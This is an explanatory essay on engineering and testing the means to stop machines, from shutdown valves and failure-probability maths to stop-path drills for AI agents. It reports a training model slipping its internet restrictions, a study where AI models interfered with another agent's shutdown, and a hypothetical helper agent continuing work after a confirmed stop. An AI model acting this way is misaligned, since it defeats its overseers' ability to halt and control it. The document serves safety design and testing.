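A regulator can sometimes have a fault corrected without taking the machine away from its users. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive. The company sent new software over the air, which was far less disruptive than a grounding, but drivers went on using the old software until the update reached them. Four months later, after further crashes in updated cars, the US road safety regulator began investigating whether the update was adequate.

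## Building and testing the means to stop

An order to stop a machine works only if the equipment that carries it out works. That equipment may sit unused for years, so a fault can stay hidden until somebody needs to stop the machine. Engineers use the term "stop path" for everything that must work between the decision to stop and the machine coming to rest.

### From the sensor to the valve

Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* uses a storage tank as an example. An ordinary control system fills the tank through a valve, and if that valve opens when it shouldn't, the tank can overflow. A separate safety system therefore has its own level sensor, small computer and shutdown valve. An AI agent's stop path has similar parts. The table gives one way each part can fail unnoticed.

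| Part of the stop path | Storage tank | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | The level sensor sticks at a normal reading | The monitor covers only some of the agent's tools |
| Deciding to stop | A technician bypassed the safety computer during repairs and forgot to reconnect it | Staff see an alert but don't know who should act on it |
| Passing on the order | The small valve that should release the air holding the shutdown valve open has jammed | The stop message waits until the current task is over |
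| Stopping the machine | The shutdown valve has seized, or closes but leaks | The agent has a second access key that nobody cancelled |

Emergency-stop buttons are designed to handle several such failures. Pressing the button forces its electrical contacts apart, even if they have stuck together, and it stays down until somebody releases it. In a circuit that Control Design describes, the button switches off two contactors (heavy switches that supply the motor), and a relay checks that both have opened. If one contactor welds shut, the other still cuts the power, and the relay can prevent a restart. The standards do not allow a touchscreen button, which would work only if the screen and its software were working.

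### Keeping the stop path independent

If the tank's control system and safety system shared a level sensor that stuck at a low reading, that single fault would make the control system keep filling the tank and prevent the safety system from detecting the danger. A shared power supply can have the same effect. At Lac-Mégantic, the brakes depended on the engine that the firefighters shut down.

OpenAI had to rebuild part of its means of stopping a model after a failure in September 2026. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a model in training got past its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, and staff were unsure whether it should have. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

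The company has since introduced a system called Control Room. Every research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing any output. If somebody has stopped the job, the model produces nothing more for it, whether or not the job's own program stops. The block can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the servers store recent permissions to save time. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's other programs may keep running, so staff still have to deal with whatever those programs are doing.

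### When lost power or a lost signal causes a stop

Designers can build a machine so that many faults stop it automatically. In a typical shutdown valve, a spring pushes the valve closed, and air pressure holds it open only while an electric current flows. If the wire breaks or the air supply fails, the valve closes. Many sensors send a small current even when their reading is zero, so the safety computer can detect a broken wire.

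These arrangements turn hidden faults into unnecessary stops, which people notice at once, but they don't help if the valve has seized. According to Mint's *How OpenAI’s New Control Room Will Monitor AI Safety Risk*, Control Room follows the same principle, stopping model output if the system itself fails. For research, such a stop mostly means lost time.

A program can also freeze while its power is on. To detect this, engineers use a watchdog timer, which the program must reset at regular intervals. If the timer runs out, a separate circuit restarts the computer or puts the machine in its safe state. With a time limit of half a second, a conveyor moving at 2 metres per second can travel a metre before the watchdog acts, but a much shorter limit might stop the conveyor whenever the program was merely busy.

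If a background routine resets the watchdog timer, the resets may continue while the main calculation is stuck. A better design resets the timer only after every important task has reported progress. Even then, a watchdog cannot detect a program that is running normally but producing wrong answers.

An access key that expires ends an AI agent's access on time, even if the operator has lost contact with the agent. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky recommends giving an agent that maintains a network a key that lasts only for the maintenance period, with the same limit on any helpers it starts.

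### Machines that must keep going

Stopping is the wrong default for a machine that is unsafe at rest. If an aircraft's engine controller cut off the fuel whenever it lost a sensor, a small fault could become an emergency. Designers of such machines provide a simpler fallback mode, such as fixed-rate pacing in a pacemaker, and enough spare channels and stored power to keep that mode working.

Spacecraft have a timer that switches them to a backup receiver if no command arrives for a set period, in case the main receiver has failed. In April 1978 controllers neglected to send Voyager 2 a command for a week, and the timer switched it to a backup receiver that turned out to be faulty. The main receiver failed for good soon after the spacecraft switched back to it, and Voyager 2 has depended on the faulty one ever since. The timer had raised a false alarm, but without a backup the spacecraft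 could not have received any commands after the main receiver failed.

### How often a stop path fails

Engineers rate a rarely used stop mechanism by its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it won't work when needed. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) applies this measure to safety functions that a plant needs no more than once a year.

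Suppose a shutdown valve develops a hidden, dangerous fault on average once in a million hours. Call this rate *λ*, and the time between tests *τ*. The chance of a fault during one interval is about *λτ*. The fault is equally likely to begin early or late in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half of it:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ *λτ*/2

If the valve is tested every year (8,760 hours), the average fraction of time it is out of action is 0.0044, or about 38 hours a year. If it is tested every five years, the fraction is 0.022.

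IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, has four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

By this measure the valve reaches level 2 with yearly tests but only level 1 with tests every five years. The standard also sets requirements for the design and management of the system, so a low probability of failure is not enough by itself.

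The level applies to the whole stop path. If the parts are reliable and fail independently, the path's probability of failure is roughly the sum of theirs. With 0.001 for the sensor, 0.0001 for the computer and 0.0044 for the valve, the total is 0.0055. Even a perfect sensor would only lower it to 0.0045, so money for improvements should go to the valve first.

The failure rate is often the least certain number in the calculation. Lundteigen and Rausand work out that a part with two such faults per million hours would go through about 56 yearly tests before one found a fault. The operators of a plant with one such part therefore learn very little about the rate from their own records and have to rely on data from many plants.

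### What a second valve adds

The plant could put a second valve in the same pipe, so that either one can stop the flow. If the valves failed independently, the chance that both had failed by time *t* after a test would be about (*λt*)². Averaged over the interval between tests, this chance is (*λτ*)²/3, or 0.000026 with yearly tests, about 170 times lower than for a single valve.

Real valves in the same pipe share many causes of failure. They may come from the same faulty batch, corrode in the same liquid, or pass through the hands of a technician who reassembles both wrongly. Engineers call this common-cause failure. A simple model assumes that a share *β* of the faults disables both valves at once:

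average ≈ ((1 − *β*)*λτ*)²/3 + *βλτ*/2

If *β* is 5%, the first term is 0.000023 and the second is 0.00022, for a total of 0.00024. Common causes then account for about 90% of the total, and the second valve makes the stop path 18 times less likely to fail, instead of 170 times. In this model a third identical valve would lower the total only to 0.00022, because the common causes would disable that valve too.

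The 5% share may be too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. They recommended raising an industry handbook's figures from 5% to 12% for shutdown valves and from 7% to 15% for fire and gas detectors. At 12%, the average for the two valves rises to 0.00055. The share varied greatly between installations, and some recorded no common-cause failures for certain types of equipment, so a plant should look at its own conditions before using these averages. It can lower the share by buying valves of different designs and having different people maintain them.

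How staff carry out repairs can matter even more. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of channels in a plant that keeps running during repairs, each of which takes a month. Disconnecting both channels whenever one fails adds about 0.0015 to the average, six times the total for the two valves at a *β* of 5%. Disconnecting only the faulty channel adds about 0.00004.

### False stops and missed stops

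A second sensor that can stop the plant can also stop it when nothing is wrong. The table compares four arrangements of sensors, using the same rate of hidden faults, yearly tests and a 5% share of common-cause faults. It also assumes that each sensor gives a false signal once in ten years, that 5% of false signals affect every sensor, and that staff repair a sensor within a day of a false signal.

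| What it takes to stop the plant | Chance of missing a real emergency | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| A signal from the only sensor | 0.0044 | One in 10 years |
| A signal from either of two sensors | 0.00024 | One in 5 years |
| Signals from both of two sensors | 0.0085 | One in 200 years |
| Signals from any two of three sensors | 0.00029 | One in 200 years |

If a real emergency occurs once in ten years, replacing the single sensor with two, either of which can stop the plant, prevents about one missed emergency every 2,400 years. It also causes roughly one more false stop every ten years. Ignoring the price of the extra sensor, this is worthwhile if a missed emergency does more than about 230 times as much harm as a false stop. The harm from a false stop should include the danger of restarting the plant. Three sensors with a two-out-of-three vote avoid most of this trade-off, so they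 suit plants where a false stop does a lot of harm.

For AI systems, the doubtful signal is usually an alert that somebody has to interpret. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule causes more false stops but misses fewer real problems, which is reasonable for research because a paused run can usually continue later. The time limit is an important addition to Control Room, because a block that takes 35 seconds does little good if staff spend two hours deciding whether to use it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

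### An attack on the safety system

These calculations assume that faults occur by chance. An attacker can disable every channel at once, and can choose to do it when the plant most needs them.

The Triton malware gave attackers this kind of control over the Saudi plant's safety controllers. The plant shut down unexpectedly in June 2017, and staff blamed an equipment fault. In August several controllers shut it down again, and the investigation uncovered the malware. The security company FireEye reported that the controllers had stopped the plant because the copies of the program in their processors failed a consistency check. It judged that the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while developing a way to do physical damage.

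Nobody was hurt, but if the reprogramming had gone smoothly, the plant might have kept running without its protection, and the staff would probably not have known until an emergency. In 2022 US prosecutors announced charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack.

Each controller had three processors, which protected it against the failure of any one of them but gave little protection against a malicious program, since all three ran the same program. The system was designed to stop the plant when something was wrong, which limited the damage and exposed the attack. An unexplained shutdown therefore deserves a proper investigation even after the plant has restarted safely.

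Plant operators can protect a safety controller by keeping it on a separate network, limiting who can change its program, and regularly comparing that program with a trusted copy. They can also add protection that contains no software, such as a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens when the pressure gets high enough and can't be reprogrammed remotely.

### Updating a safety controller without exposing it

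The simplest way to prevent such an attack would be to make the controller's program impossible to change. But then engineers would have to replace the hardware to correct a wrong pressure limit or repair a security flaw like the one in Abbott's pacemakers. A controller that accepts changes easily is also easier for an attacker to alter.

The controllers in the Saudi plant had a key switch that could block new programs, but it had been set to allow them. Such a switch is a good compromise because a person has to be present to allow a change. It works only if staff turn it back afterwards, so an alarm should sound whenever the controller can accept a new program. Engineers can also require a second person's approval, make changes only while the plant is shut down, and test the whole stop path before restarting.

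A spacecraft has nobody on board to turn a key, so its designers can instead put the most basic recovery program in permanent memory and allow updates to the rest. An AI agent's operator can store the code that stops the agent where the agent has no write permission. In each case, a smaller protected program is likely to need fewer updates.

### Tests that move the valve only partway

The formula *λτ*/2 assumes that each test finds every fault. Closing a shutdown valve completely is the best way to test it, but usually stops production. *Les Probabilités Défaillance comme Indicateurs de Performance des Barrières Techniques de Sécurité* (2009) explains that plants therefore often close the valve only partway, for example by a quarter of a turn. This partial test shows that the valve has not seized, but not that it will close fully and hold back the flow. Other devices are even harder to test.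 A full test would destroy a disc that bursts to relieve pressure, and filling a building with toxic gas to check the detectors would be more dangerous than leaving them untested.

Suppose a partial test finds 70% of the valve's faults, and a full test every five years finds the rest. With a partial test every year, the average probability of failure is:

0.7 × 0.0044 + 0.3 × 0.022 = 0.0097

This is more than twice the figure for yearly full tests, and only just within level 2. Monthly partial tests would lower it only to about 0.007, because most of the remaining risk comes from faults that the partial test cannot find.

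Even the full test misses some faults. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) includes a class of failures that only a real emergency reveals, and Lundteigen (2007) describes a method that adds a separate term for them. For instance, a level sensor might pass every test with clean water but fail in the foaming liquid that fills the tank during an accident. Testing more often would not reveal such a fault, so engineers have to make the test more like the emergency.

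### Breaking software on purpose

Software engineers can test a stop path by deliberately causing the faults it should handle, a practice called fault injection. Netflix popularized it with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers were available to deal with any problems.

To test an AI agent's harness, an engineer might freeze the harness in the middle of a task and check whether a watchdog ends the agent's programs. The engineer could also disconnect the monitor, delay the stop command, or make the service that issues permissions unavailable. The expected result should be written down before each test, because a surprising result is otherwise easy to explain away. Early tests should run on a copy of the system with no access to real accounts, because the agent will keep working if the stop fails.

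In October 2026, US government agencies issued voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, and recommended planning for such failures. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it, and after an incident should check that the shutdown mechanisms work before restarting the agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that organisations should design their controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them.

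### Stand-down drills for teams of agents

In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed that organisations give agents no access to their systems until the agents pass a "stand-down drill". In the drill, the organisation orders the agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer reach any systems. It has to test the agents as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together.

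Some experimental evidence supports testing whole teams of agents. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes a study in which Knecht, Schaller and colleagues tested whether 17 AI models would interfere with the shutdown of another agent. The models interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The settings were artificial, so real teams may interfere more or less often, but the results suggest that testing a single agent is not enough.

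Tsipursky describes a similar drill for companies that run broadband networks. Combining the two proposals gives a procedure like this:

1. Give the team a harmless simulated job that includes helper agents, a message waiting to go out and a queued change to an account.
2. Withdraw the team's permission halfway through, without warning.
3. Try the agents' access keys from outside to confirm that they no longer work.
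4. Check with the receiving systems that the message and the change did not go through.
5. Look for helpers that are still running, and check again after any scheduled jobs should have started.
6. Compare the agents' logs with independent records of what happened.

Shutdown drills need independent checks because the control panel may be wrong. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military supply system whose main screen confirms a stop while a helper agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service. Testers who relied on the screen would record the drill as a success.

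A failed drill shows that something needs fixing, but passing shows only that the stop path worked once, for that team, with those tools and permissions. The organisation needs to repeat the drill if it adds a tool or changes the model. The agents might also behave differently if they can tell that it is a drill, though this matters less when the stop works without their cooperation.

Even a long run of successful drills leaves considerable uncertainty. A stop path that failed 14% of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of passing 20 independent drills in a row. To show with 95% confidence that it fails no more often than the valve with yearly tests, an organisation would need about 680 drills without a failure. Software makes that many drills feasible, but they would all have to resemble the emergency in which the stop is eventually needed. An organisation can vary the tasks,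 the timing and the faults it injects, but only in ways it has thought of.
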